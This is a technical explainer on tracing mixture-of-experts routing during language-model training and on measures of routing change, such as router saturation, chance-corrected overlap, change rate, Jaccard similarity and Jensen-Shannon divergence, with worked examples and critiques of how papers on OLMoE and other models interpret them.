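Some models limit how many tokens an expert can take from a batch. Suppose a batch has 2,048 tokens and a layer has 32 experts with k = 2. Each expert gets 128 tokens on average. If the limit is 160 and 200 tokens choose expert 5, that expert will not process 40 of them, and those 40 may end up with one expert or none.

If each expert can process only a limited number of tokens, some of the router's choices are not carried out, so the trace should record both the choices and what was computed. The simplest way is to save the chosen expert numbers as usual and add a yes-or-no mark for whether each expert processed the token. OpenMoE has such limits, and Zhou and colleagues kept its original software and rules, counting only the assignments that went through. Those counts suit a study of what the experts compute, but a study of the router also needs the rejected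 choices. Without them, a token might seem to have changed experts when its preferred expert was full.

When experts have limited capacity, batch composition affects the trace much more than rounding does. Whether an expert has room for a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so changing the batches between checkpoints could change the trace even with exact arithmetic.

#### Experts that choose tokens

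Each expert can instead pick the tokens it scores highest. This gives every expert the same number of tokens, but a token can end up with twelve experts, one, or none. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this method for OLMoE and found that letting tokens choose experts worked better.

When experts pick tokens, more than eight experts can pick the same one, so a table with eight places per token can't hold the record. One solution is to save 64 bits per token at each layer, one for each expert, with a 1 if the expert picked the token. This takes eight bytes, the same as eight one-byte expert numbers. It loses the order of the experts, so any weights have to go in a separate file. The whole batch must also stay the same across checkpoints, because every token competes with all the others for a place, and a later token in a document can take an earlier one's place.

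#### Balancing biases

DeepSeek-V3 and some other recent models keep their experts balanced by adding a bias to each expert's score. Training lowers the bias of experts that have been getting too many tokens and raises it for those getting too few. The router uses the biased scores to choose experts, but computes the routing weights from the scores without the bias.

Suppose three experts have scores of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.48, their biases are 0, −0.03 and +0.02, and k = 2. Adding the biases gives 0.60, 0.47 and 0.50, so the first and third experts process the token. Someone who saved only the original scores and took the top two would wrongly record the first and second, and the trace would show no sign of the error.

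This mistake is easy to make because software often handles the bias separately. For example, the routing function in vLLM's *cpu fused moe* takes the router logits and the correction bias as separate inputs. It is safest to record the expert indices after the selection step, as vLLM does, instead of recomputing them from the scores.

Saving the biases for each checkpoint also helps, and it adds only one number per expert in each layer. In the example, if the second expert's bias later rose to +0.01, its total would become 0.51 and it would replace the third expert, even though the token's scores hadn't changed. A researcher with the saved biases can tell that the switch came from balancing. OLMoE and FLAME-MoE balance their experts with a training penalty instead, so their top scores correctly identify the chosen experts.

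## How is router saturation calculated, and what does a value mean?

Router saturation reduces two routing traces of the same text to one percentage per layer. For each token, take the experts chosen at an earlier checkpoint, count how many of them the final checkpoint also chooses, and divide by k. Then average over all the tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the measure. In symbols, it is:

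$$S(t) = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|A_i \cap B_i\right|$$

*S*(*t*) is the saturation at checkpoint *t*, and *N* is the number of tokens. $A_i$ is the set of k experts for token *i* at checkpoint *t*, and $B_i$ is its set at the final checkpoint, *T*. The vertical bars give the number of experts that appear in both sets.

The invented trace for "The cat slept" has k = 2. In its second layer, the calculation goes as follows:

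| Token | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | In both | Share of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2/2 |
| cat | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 2/2 |
| slept | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 2 | 1/2 |

The average is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, so saturation is 83%. In the first layer, "The" keeps both experts and the other two tokens keep neither, which gives (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33%.

In OLMoE, k = 8. Suppose a token goes to experts 3, 9, 14, 22, 37, 41, 50 and 58 at an early checkpoint and to 3, 9, 17, 22, 37, 41, 46 and 63 at the final one. Experts 3, 9, 22, 37 and 41 are in both lists, so this token contributes 5/8, or 62.5%.

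It's best to report each layer separately, as Kang and colleagues do for FLAME-MoE. Averaging the two toy layers would give 58%, which describes neither. The formula also counts every occurrence of a token equally, so commas and words like "the" affect the result far more than rare words do. "Tuesday" could be routed to entirely different experts without noticeably changing the average.

### How much agreement chance would produce

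Two checkpoints that selected experts at random would still sometimes select the same ones. If the earlier checkpoint selects eight of the 64 experts at random for a token, each of the eight experts selected at the final checkpoint has an 8 in 64 chance of being among them. The expected number of matches is therefore 8 × 8/64 = 1, and dividing by k = 8 gives a chance overlap of 1/8, or 12.5%. For the top-ranked expert alone (k = 1), it is 1/64, or 1.6%.

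Individual tokens would vary around that average. About 32% would share no experts between the two checkpoints, 42% would share one, 21% two, and 5% three or more. Five or more matches, as in the example above, would happen about once in 2,800 tokens.

The toy trace has only six experts, so chance overlap is 2/6, or 33%. The first layer's saturation of 33% is therefore no higher than chance.

All these figures assume that tokens use the experts equally. If they don't, chance overlap depends on how often each expert is chosen at the two checkpoints:

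$$\text{Chance overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} p_j^{(t)}\, p_j^{(T)}$$

Here $p_j^{(t)}$ is the share of tokens routed to expert *j* as one of their k experts at checkpoint *t*. If the two checkpoints route independently, the probability that both send a token to expert *j* is the product of the two shares. Summing these products over all experts gives the expected number of matches per token, and dividing by k gives the expected share of matching experts. When every expert has a share of 8/64, the sum is 64 × (1/8)² = 1, and dividing by k = 8 again gives 12.5%.

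Now suppose that eight popular experts each serve half of all tokens and the other 56 split the remaining places evenly, so each of those serves about 7%. If the same eight are popular at both checkpoints, chance overlap rises to 29%, and a saturation of 60% exceeds chance by less.

If every token goes to the same eight experts at both checkpoints, saturation is 100% even though the router doesn't distinguish between tokens. A run without a load-balancing loss could come close to this.

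Uneven use can also lower chance overlap below 12.5%. If one group of eight experts is popular early and a different group is popular at the end, chance overlap falls to about 10%.

The chance baseline depends on the probe text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE uses its experts fairly evenly on C4, the web text on which they measured saturation, so 12.5% is a reasonable baseline for their results. It would be too low for scientific papers, because nearly all arXiv tokens have one particular first-layer expert among their eight. If that were true at both checkpoints and the other seven choices were spread evenly across the remaining experts, chance overlap in that layer would be about 22%.

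One can estimate the baseline from saved traces by pairing each token's experts at the early checkpoint with those of a randomly chosen token at the final checkpoint, then calculating saturation as usual. The result matches the formula, apart from a little sampling error.

### Correcting for chance

To put chance agreement at zero and perfect agreement at one, subtract the chance overlap *C* from the saturation *S* and divide by the most that could be left:

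$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S - C}{1 - C}$$

For OLMoE with k = 8 and even expert use, a saturation of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 54%. A saturation of 80% becomes about 77%. The correction matters more when the router chooses a larger share of the experts, as these examples for an uncorrected saturation of 60% show:

| Router | Chance overlap | 60% after correction |
|---|---|---|
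| 8 of 64 experts (OLMoE) | 12.5% | 54% |
| Top-ranked expert of 64 | 1.6% | 59% |
| 2 of 32 experts (OpenMoE) | 6.3% | 57% |
| 2 of 8 experts (Mixtral) | 25% | 47% |

Researchers already use this correction for another problem, feature selection. Someone might pick the k genes, out of n, that best predict a disease, and want to know whether a different sample of patients would have led to the same choice. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives a measure for this called Kuncheva's consistency index:

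$$I_C = \frac{rn - k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

In this formula, *r* is the number of features in both sets. Dividing the top and bottom by *kn* gives the corrected saturation, where *r*/*k* is the saturation and *k*/*n* is the chance overlap. The index therefore assumes that experts are used equally, so the more general baseline is better for comparing routers with uneven loads.

*Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) gives the index's range as −1 to +1. But with 8 of 64 experts, the lowest possible value is −0.14, which occurs when no experts match.

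*A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design* also mentions Kuncheva's suggestion that values above 0.5 indicate high stability. In OLMoE, a value of 0.5 would correspond to a saturation of about 56%, or 4.5 matching experts out of 8. Kuncheva's cut-off was suggested for feature selection, and there's no particular reason to think it also marks the point where routing has settled.

### What 60% does and doesn't mean

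A saturation of 60% means that an average of 4.8 out of 8 experts match. It is easy to misread this as 60% of tokens keeping all eight. Very different patterns can produce the same average:

| Invented pattern | Tokens that keep all eight | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of tokens keep five experts and 20% keep four | 0% | 60% |
| 54% keep all eight and the rest choose at random | 54% | 60% |
| 60% keep all eight and the rest keep none | 60% | 60% |

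So the share of tokens with an unchanged set could be anything from zero to 60%. If each expert had an independent 60% chance of matching, only 1.7% of tokens would keep all eight. The true figure is probably higher, because some tokens are likely to be easier to route than others, which would concentrate the matches on those tokens. Even at 80% saturation, independent matches would leave only 17% of tokens with the same eight experts. Saturation must exceed 87.5%, or seven experts out of eight, to guarantee that at least one token has kept its full set.

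Muennighoff and colleagues seem to overstate their result. They found that up to about 60% of top-8 routing had saturated at step 5,000, which they round to 1% of pretraining, and concluded that the model "already uses the same 8 experts" as it will at the end. But at 60% saturation, an average of 3.2 of a token's 8 experts still differ from its final ones, and "up to" means that more differ in other layers. A more accurate conclusion is that, in the layers with the highest saturation, more than half of a token's final experts are already in place.

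The formula compares only two checkpoints, so a match doesn't mean the token kept that expert throughout the steps between them, although the word "saturated" can suggest this. A token might be routed to expert 12 at step 5,000, lose it by step 120,000 and get it back before the end of training, and expert 12 would still count as a match for the early checkpoint.

Anyone with the traces can avoid the first misreading by publishing the share of tokens with each number of matches from zero to eight, along with the average. This takes nine numbers per layer and needs no extra runs of the model.

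### What the measure leaves out

Saturation counts all of a token's experts equally. Suppose two tokens each keep seven of their eight experts, but one loses an expert with a routing weight of 0.40 and the other loses one with a weight of 0.02. Both score 87.5%, although the layer's output probably changes much more for the first token. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the router can keep adjusting the weights even at 100% saturation.

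The order of the experts doesn't affect saturation either. In the toy trace, the token "The" scores 100% in the second layer even though experts 3 and 0 have swapped order.

Saturation also doesn't measure how narrowly an expert missed selection. If the eighth and ninth experts are nearly tied for many tokens in a layer, its saturation could stay well below 100% even though its router scores hardly change. The selection margins saved with the trace can be used to check this, for example by calculating saturation separately for tokens with wide and narrow margins.

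### Why the choice of k matters

Muennighoff and colleagues also calculate saturation for k = 1, using only the expert with the highest routing weight. OLMoE still sends each token to eight experts, so this measures whether the same expert keeps the highest weight.

A token can score very differently at k = 8 and k = 1. If it keeps the same eight experts but the first two swap places, it scores 100% at k = 8 and zero at k = 1. If it keeps its top expert and replaces the other seven, it scores 12.5% at k = 8 and 100% at k = 1. Either value of k can give the higher score. In OLMoE, top-1 saturation rises more slowly than top-8, while Kang and colleagues found higher scores at smaller k in FLAME-MoE.

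If k is larger than the number of experts the router chooses, saturation includes experts that don't process the token. Kang and colleagues report FLAME-MoE's saturation for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, but its router chooses only six experts per token. The other two experts that process each token are shared. If k = 8 covers the router's eight highest-scoring experts, the seventh and eighth don't process the token, and replacing either of them with another unchosen expert doesn't change where the token goes.

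If the eight include the shared experts instead, two always match, and the overlap expected by chance rises to about 32%. Kang and colleagues also give results for k = 6 in an appendix, and those are the right ones for judging whether tokens still go to the same experts.

In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026) set k to the number of experts the router selects. They trained small language models with 66 experts per layer, two of which are shared in some models. They calculated saturation over eight experts for the models without shared experts and over six for the others. The overlap expected by chance is 12.1% when choosing 8 of 66 experts and 9.4% when choosing 6 of the 64 that aren't shared, so correcting for chance makes the comparison a little fairer.

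Raising k also raises the overlap expected by chance. With 64 experts, this is 25% for k = 16 and 50% for k = 32. At k = 64, both sets contain every expert, so saturation is always 100%.

### The effect of using the final checkpoint

The saturation curve always ends at 100%, because the last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. Checkpoints shortly before the end usually score high too, because little training happens between them and the final one. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that routing is settling.

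Imagine a router that never settles. In every tenth of training, it loses a tenth of its above-chance agreement with any earlier checkpoint, at the same pace from start to finish. Compare it with a router that changes a lot early in training and very little later. The table gives invented saturation values for both, first with the final checkpoint as the reference and then with the halfway checkpoint:

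| Training completed | Steady change, final reference | Settling, final reference | Steady change, halfway reference | Settling, halfway reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| 30% | 54% | 81% | 83% | 87% |
| 50% | 64% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 76% | 97% | 83% | 96% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% | 70% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 93% |

With the final checkpoint as the reference, both curves rise to 100%. With the halfway checkpoint as the reference, agreement for the steadily changing router falls equally fast on both sides, while agreement for the settling router is much lower before the halfway point than after it.

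The shape of the ordinary curve can also help distinguish steady change from settling. The curve gets steeper towards the end if the router changes steadily, but rises quickly and then levels off if the router settles. A single value can't separate the two. The steadily changing router is already at 46% saturation a tenth of the way through training, well above chance, even though it never settles. Nguyen and colleagues, however, read high saturation at early checkpoints as a sign that the router has quickly settled into a stable pattern.

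Trying a different reference checkpoint for OLMoE doesn't require running the model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the model's routing records separately from the checkpoints, in a dataset called *analysis_olmoe*. It has files for steps 5,000, 120,000, 245,000 and 490,000, plus one without a step number, presumably for the finished model. According to Ai2's code repository for the project, these records are enough to reproduce the saturation figure, so they should also be enough to compare any two of the five checkpoints.

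The reference checkpoint, step 245,000, is almost equally far from step 5,000 (240,000 steps earlier) and step 490,000 (245,000 steps later). If routing changed at a steady pace, the reference should overlap about equally with both. If routing was settling, the overlap with step 490,000 should be clearly higher.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) also compares pairs of checkpoints on a fixed stream of validation text, but uses a different measure of agreement.

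The final checkpoint is also an arbitrary reference because it depends on when the developers stopped training. If OLMoE had been trained for another trillion tokens, its final expert sets would have been somewhat different, and the saturation at step 5,000 would probably have been lower.

The finished OLMoE was also annealed, which could have moved some tokens to other experts and so changed the saturation of every earlier checkpoint. Using step 1,200,000 as the reference instead would remove this effect, and comparing that checkpoint with the finished model would show how large it was.

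## Which other measures of routing change are there, and what does each detect?

Router saturation compares each checkpoint's chosen experts with those of the final checkpoint. It can't show how much routing changed between two checkpoints in the middle of training, whether the router's scores moved, or whether an expert began to receive a different kind of text. Other measures can show these changes, and most need only the routing traces that saturation already uses. The measures often differ widely on how much routing changed between the same two checkpoints, so calling routing "stable" means little without naming the measure used.

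### Comparing the chosen experts

In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the router change rate, which compares each checkpoint with the next one:

$$\text{Change rate}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\left|E_i^{(t+1)} \setminus E_i^{(t)}\right|}{k}$$

Here $E_i^{(t)}$ is the set of *k* experts for token *i* at checkpoint *t*, where *t* numbers saved checkpoints, not training steps. The backslash means "in the first set but not the second". The formula gives the fraction of each token's *k* experts that are new at the later checkpoint, averaged over all *N* tokens.

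In the first layer of the invented trace for "The cat slept", "The" gains no new experts and "cat" and "slept" gain two each, so the change rate is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 67%. In the second layer, only "slept" gains one new expert, so the rate is (0 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 17%.

When k is fixed, a token loses one expert for each one it gains, so the change rate is 100% minus the overlap between the two checkpoints. If the expert choices in two OLMoE checkpoints were independent, they would still overlap by 12.5%, and the change rate would be about 87.5% rather than 100%.

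*LibMoE* (Nguyen et al.) defines a similar measure, the expert change rate, as the fraction of token-to-expert assignments that differ between consecutive checkpoints. This definition doesn't specify whether the order of a token's experts matters. In the second layer of the toy trace, the token "The" goes from experts 3 and 0 to experts 0 and 3. Comparing the experts as sets gives a change of 0% for that token, but comparing them rank by rank gives 100%. Anyone comparing change rates from two papers needs to know which method each one used.

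Exact-set match is stricter. It is the share of tokens that have the same complete set of experts at both checkpoints:

$$\text{Exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[A_i = B_i\right]$$

$A_i$ and $B_i$ are the token's expert sets at the two checkpoints, and the term in the sum is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they aren't. The toy trace scores 33% in the first layer and 67% in the second. Chance agreement is practically zero in OLMoE. This measure can't distinguish a token with one of its eight experts replaced from a token with all eight replaced. If each changed token has only one expert replaced, a change rate of 1% means that 8% of tokens no longer have the same set.

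Top-1 match is the share of tokens that have the same highest-scoring expert at two checkpoints. It is like saturation with k = 1, but it can compare any two checkpoints. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) applies it to models trained on repeated data, using a fixed sample of web text and averaging over layers. Some checkpoints in that study are 200 steps apart and others 1,000, so the researchers compare values only between runs with the same spacing. The same precaution makes sense for the router change rate.

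Top-1 match does not detect changes to the other seven experts OLMoE chooses for each token. It also counts a swap between a token's first two experts as a mismatch, even if their weights are 0.151 and 0.150 and the layer's output barely changes.

### Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity divides the number of experts in both sets by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If both sets contain k experts and share a fraction *s* of them, then *sk* experts are in both sets and 2*k* − *sk* are in at least one. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

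$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

An overlap of 60% therefore corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%, and an overlap of 80% corresponds to about 67%. Mistaking a Jaccard score for saturation would make routing look much less stable than it is.

The conversion works for a single token but not for an average over tokens, as two of the earlier patterns with 60% saturation show. If 80% of tokens keep five of their eight experts and 20% keep four, the average Jaccard similarity is 43%. If 60% of tokens keep all eight and the rest keep none, the average is 60%. So for a given saturation, a higher average Jaccard similarity means that the matches are concentrated in fewer tokens.

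For the same reason, chance agreement is slightly higher than the conversion suggests. The formula converts an overlap of 12.5% to 6.7%, but *RA-MoE* (2026), which compares the experts a model uses in different languages, reports an average of 7.06% over a million random pairs of sets of 8 experts out of 64.

Jaccard similarity is most useful when the number of experts per token varies. If a token has four experts at one checkpoint and six at the next, including the original four, it isn't clear what k should be, but the Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 67%. In some of the models in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, a token can have any number of experts, including none. A token with no experts at either checkpoint counts as a perfect match, and a token with experts at only one of them counts as zero.

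For their main score, the researchers pool every combination of token, layer and expert before dividing. They call the result weighted Jaccard, although it doesn't use routing weights, and they chose it because it separated the routing methods most clearly. With a fixed k, the distribution of matches doesn't affect the pooled score, so both 60% patterns above would give 43%.

The paper also defines three related measures. One is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared experts divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The others, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence, give each chosen expert an equal share of the token and measure how far the shares differ. When k is fixed, as in OLMoE, Dice equals the overlap share and the other two equal the change rate (using base-2 logarithms for the divergence). Reporting all of them would then add no information, although it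 would look like independent confirmation.

### Comparing the router's scores

The set of experts chosen for a token changes only when a score crosses the cut-off between eighth and ninth place, so comparing sets can miss large changes in the scores and pick up very small ones. Comparing the scores directly requires saving all 64 router logits for each token.

Rank correlation checks whether the router puts the experts in the same order. For each token, rank the 64 experts by logit at both checkpoints and let $d_j$ be the difference between expert *j*'s two ranks. If no scores are tied, Spearman's rank correlation for *n* experts is:

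$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. Adding a constant to every logit or doubling them all doesn't change the correlation, so using it is safer than comparing raw logits.

But 56 of the 64 ranks belong to experts that don't process the token. If the top eight swap ranks with the experts ranked 9 to 16, so that rank 1 becomes rank 9, rank 2 becomes rank 10 and so on, the token has eight new experts, but the rank correlation is still 0.98. If instead the top eight keep their ranks and the other 56 are shuffled randomly, the correlation drops to about 0.33 on average, although the token's routing hasn't changed.

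Rank correlation measures whether the router's overall ordering of experts has survived, so a value of 0.98 is no evidence that tokens keep their experts. It can, however, help explain a change found by other measures. If overlap is low but rank correlation is high, the tokens have probably moved to experts that were already close to being chosen.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that softmax produces from the logits. If *P* is a token's distribution over experts at one checkpoint, *Q* its distribution at another, and *M* the average of the two, then:

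$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log_2 \frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log_2 \frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no experts in common. (With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69.)

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the routing probabilities change, so it detects large changes in weight that leave the expert set intact, but it is small when experts with similar probabilities replace each other. For example, a token in a layer with four experts and k = 2 might have probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. If the second and third probabilities trade places, one of the token's two experts changes, but the divergence is only about 0.013. If the first and second trade places, both experts stay the same, but the divergence is about 0.14, more than ten times as large.

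The divergence also rises when the router concentrates more probability on the top experts, even if the ranking of experts stays the same. Doubling every logit, for example, would raise the divergence but leave the rank correlation at 1.

*RASET* (2026) reports Jensen-Shannon divergence alongside top-8 overlap, a sensible pairing because each detects differences the other misses. The paper compares different inputs to one model, but the divergence formula works equally well for one token at two checkpoints. Calculating the divergence for each token and then averaging shows how much the routing of individual tokens changed, whereas averaging the probabilities over all tokens first shows only how much the average distribution changed.

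### Comparing totals

Expert load is the simplest total. If $L_j^{(t)}$ is the share of a layer's assignments that go to expert *j* at checkpoint *t*, the change in load between checkpoints *t* and *u* is:

$$\text{Load change} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left| L_j^{(t)} - L_j^{(u)} \right|$$

The half is there because any share that one expert loses goes to another, so the sum counts it twice.

Load can stay the same even when many tokens move, as in the first layer of the toy trace. Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 1, and the probe text has 200 tokens of code and 200 of prose. The table shows an invented starting point and two possible later checkpoints. In the first, experts 0 and 1 swap all their tokens. In the second, 30 code tokens move from expert 0 to expert 1 and 30 prose tokens move the other way.

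| | Start | Full exchange | Partial mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 0 | 80 code, 20 prose | 20 code, 80 prose | 50 code, 50 prose |
| Expert 1 | 20 code, 80 prose | 80 code, 20 prose | 50 code, 50 prose |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 50 code, 50 prose each | 50 code, 50 prose each | 50 code, 50 prose each |
| Change rate from the start | – | 50% | 15% |
| Load change from the start | – | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy of expert load | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
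| Mutual information with category | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |

After the full exchange, all 200 tokens that began with experts 0 and 1 have switched experts, but each expert still has 100 tokens. Calculating load separately for code and prose would reveal the exchange, because expert 0's share of the code tokens falls from 40% to 10%. It wouldn't reveal an exchange of tokens from the same category.

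The router change rate can never be lower than the load change, since load can't shift unless tokens change experts, but it can be far higher. To show that neurons reorganise even when routing barely changes, Zhou and colleagues looked for intervals between checkpoints in which at most 5% of the routing load shifted between experts. A much larger share of tokens could still have changed experts in those intervals, so selecting intervals with a low router change rate would be a stronger test.

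#### Routing entropy

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. For expert shares $p_j$, it is:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Entropy is 0 if one expert has a 100% share and highest when all experts have equal shares. The maximum is 2 bits for four experts and 6 bits for OLMoE's 64.

Papers use "routing entropy" for at least two different quantities. One is the entropy of the expert load, which measures how evenly the layer uses its experts. The other is the entropy of each token's routing probabilities, averaged over tokens, which measures how widely the router spreads each token's probability across experts. If the router assigns half the tokens to expert 0 with probability 1 and the other half to expert 1 with probability 1, the load entropy is 1 bit and the average token entropy is zero. During training, the load could become more even while each token's probabilities become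 more concentrated, so the first entropy would rise and the second would fall.

In *LibMoE*, Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the entropy of the routing weights of only the experts chosen for a token. This shows whether those experts contribute about equally or one dominates.

In any of these forms, entropy doesn't depend on which expert has which share. If expert 3 has 40% of the load at one checkpoint and expert 9 has 40% at the next, the entropy can be identical. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) deals with this by using both entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how a model routes different languages. Further training on several languages spread each language's tokens over more experts, but it didn't necessarily send the languages to different experts, except in the final layers. Entropy alone would not have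 shown whether the languages used different experts.

Jain's fairness index, which Nguyen and colleagues use in *On DeepSeekMoE*, also measures how evenly the load is spread across experts. It divides the square of the summed loads by the number of experts times the sum of the squared loads. With 64 experts, it ranges from 1/64, when one expert gets all the tokens, to 1, when all experts have equal loads. Like entropy, it doesn't change when experts swap loads.

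#### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a token's expert helps in guessing its category:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{e}\sum_{c} p(e,c)\log_2\frac{p(e,c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}$$

Here *p*(*e*, *c*) is the share of assignments that go to expert *e* and come from category *c*. The denominator is the share we would expect if expert and category were unrelated.

At the start of the code and prose example, code tokens routed to expert 0 make up 80/400 = 20% of assignments. If expert and category were independent, they would make up 25% × 50% = 12.5%. Adding up the terms for every expert and category gives a mutual information of 0.14 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two equally common categories. After the partial mixing, every expert has equal amounts of code and prose, so knowing the expert doesn't help predict the category, and mutual information falls to zero.

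Mutual information stays at 0.14 bits after the full exchange because the layer still separates code from prose as well as before, with the two experts' roles reversed. It therefore measures how strongly routing depends on category but doesn't show whether a particular expert keeps its role. It also depends on the categories chosen, so a layer that separates nouns from verbs perfectly could score zero on code versus prose.

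Shuffling the category labels does not always give a sufficient baseline for a score. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured mutual information between experts and three kinds of word in a small English–German model. At the layer with the highest score, the trained router scored 0.1148. Shuffled labels gave an average of 0.0003 and random routing about 0.002, but an untrained router gave 0.0274, about a quarter of the trained score.

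An untrained router can score above random routing because it sends similar vectors to similar experts, and different kinds of words already have different vectors. Some of the mutual information measured at a checkpoint may therefore have been present before the router learned anything. Comparison with the shuffled baseline rules out a sampling accident, but comparison with an untrained router better shows what training added.

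### Comparing whole routes

All the measures so far work on one layer at a time. A token's pathway is the sequence of experts that process it, from the first layer to the last. Comparing whole pathways can show whether changes in different layers affect the same tokens.

Counting how many layers changed for each token can show whether the same tokens change experts across layers, which layer averages can't. Suppose 10% of tokens change their top expert in each of OLMoE's 16 layers. If the same 10% change in every layer, the other 90% keep their whole pathway. If the changes are independent between layers, only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, keep it. The top-1 match is 90% in every layer in both cases.

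Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, compared pathways using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. They built one pathway per text sample, not per token. In each layer, they averaged the routing weights over the sample's tokens, ranked the experts, and kept the highest-ranked ones until their combined weight passed 70%. They then joined the lists from all the layers into one sequence.

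This measure is the average edit distance between different samples' routes at the same checkpoint. If it falls from one checkpoint to the next, the samples' routes have become more alike. It doesn't show how far any sample's route has moved, because two samples could both switch to new experts and stay as far apart as before. The edit distance between one sample's routes at two checkpoints would measure that movement.

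For that purpose, comparing layer by layer is usually better. In a four-layer model that selects one expert per layer, the pathways 4, 12, 7, 30 and 12, 7, 30, 5 have different experts in every layer. Their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the 4 from the first pathway and adding a 5 at the end produces the second. But this matches expert 12 in layer 2 of the first pathway with expert 12 in layer 1 of the second, and those are separate networks that happen to have the same number. Li and colleagues put markers between layers, which makes such matches less likely but doesn't rule them out.

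Edit distance should treat each expert number as one symbol. If the software compares pathways character by character, replacing expert 12 with expert 13 counts as one edit and replacing it with expert 40 counts as two, although the numbering is arbitrary.

Averaging over a sample's tokens hides exchanges, as expert load does. If two tokens in a sample exchange experts, the sample's average weights may stay the same, in which case its pathway does too.

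Another problem is that when the weights are more evenly spread, more experts are needed to reach the 70% cut-off, which lengthens the pathways and can increase the distance between them. Li and colleagues found similar trends with cut-offs between 50% and 80%. They also found only a weak correlation, 0.24, between routing entropy and edit distance across 141,530 pairs of samples, so entropy probably doesn't explain most of the variation between pairs. The correlation is weaker evidence about changes over time, because pairs differ for many reasons and a small shift in average entropy could still contribute to a small shift in average distance.

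### Why small steps can add up

A low router change rate is easily mistaken for evidence that routing has settled. Suppose that in each interval between checkpoints, 1% of the surviving original choices are replaced, and that none of the original experts ever return. After 240 intervals, roughly the number in OLMoE's series, the share of original choices left is:

$$0.99^{240} \approx 0.09$$

So 99% agreement at every step can leave 9% agreement between the first and last checkpoints. That is below OLMoE's chance overlap of 12.5% because in the example no replaced expert returns. If each replacement is chosen at random from the token's unselected experts, some original experts return and the final overlap is about 18%.

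A change rate of 1% per checkpoint interval doesn't show how much of the original routing survives, because that depends on which choices change. If the same 1% of choices flip back and forth throughout training, perhaps because their scores are nearly tied, at least 99% of the original routing survives. If each interval changes a different 1%, none of it is left after 100 intervals.

An oscillating router has the opposite pattern. If every token alternates between two completely different sets of eight experts from one checkpoint to the next, the change rate is 100% in every interval, yet the first checkpoint agrees perfectly with the third and the fifth. Someone who had saved only every second checkpoint would see no change.

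In real models, too, small changes between checkpoints can accumulate into large ones over a full training run. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each neuron in OLMoE contributes and found a median rank correlation of 0.939 between adjacent checkpoints, but only 0.337 between the first and last. They measured neurons inside the experts, not the router's choices.

*Expert Threshold Routing* finds that in its token-choice models, checkpoints close together agree strongly on routing, but the checkpoints furthest apart agree less than they do under the paper's threshold method.

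Nguyen and colleagues may have observed the same effect in *On DeepSeekMoE*. The first expert layer of their larger models took much longer than the other layers to approach its final routing, but its change rate differed only slightly from theirs. They concluded that the layer's routing is stable despite saturating slowly. But steady change in one direction would also produce both results, in which case the routing wouldn't be stable in the long run.

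The best way to distinguish steady drift, settling and oscillation is to compare every checkpoint with every other, not just with the final or halfway one, and display the overlaps as a grid. If routing drifts steadily, distant checkpoints agree less throughout training, but if the router settles, the later checkpoints keep agreeing with each other. Oscillation appears as alternating bands of high and low overlap. OLMoE's 244 checkpoints would make 29,646 pairs, while 20 evenly spaced ones make 190.

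### Choosing a measure

The router change rate and a grid of overlaps are enough to answer most questions about whether tokens keep being routed to the same experts. The other measures are worth adding for more specific questions.

| Question | Measure | Data needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did expert choice change since the last checkpoint? | Router change rate | Expert numbers | Whether changes add up or reverse |
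| How many tokens kept all their experts? | Exact-set match | Expert numbers | Whether the others lost one expert or all of them |
| Did the top-ranked expert stay the same? | Top-1 match | Expert numbers in rank order | Changes to a token's other experts |
| How similar are sets of different sizes? | Jaccard similarity | Expert numbers | Changes in routing weight |
| Did the router's ordering of all the experts change? | Rank correlation | All logits | Whether any expert crossed the cut-off |
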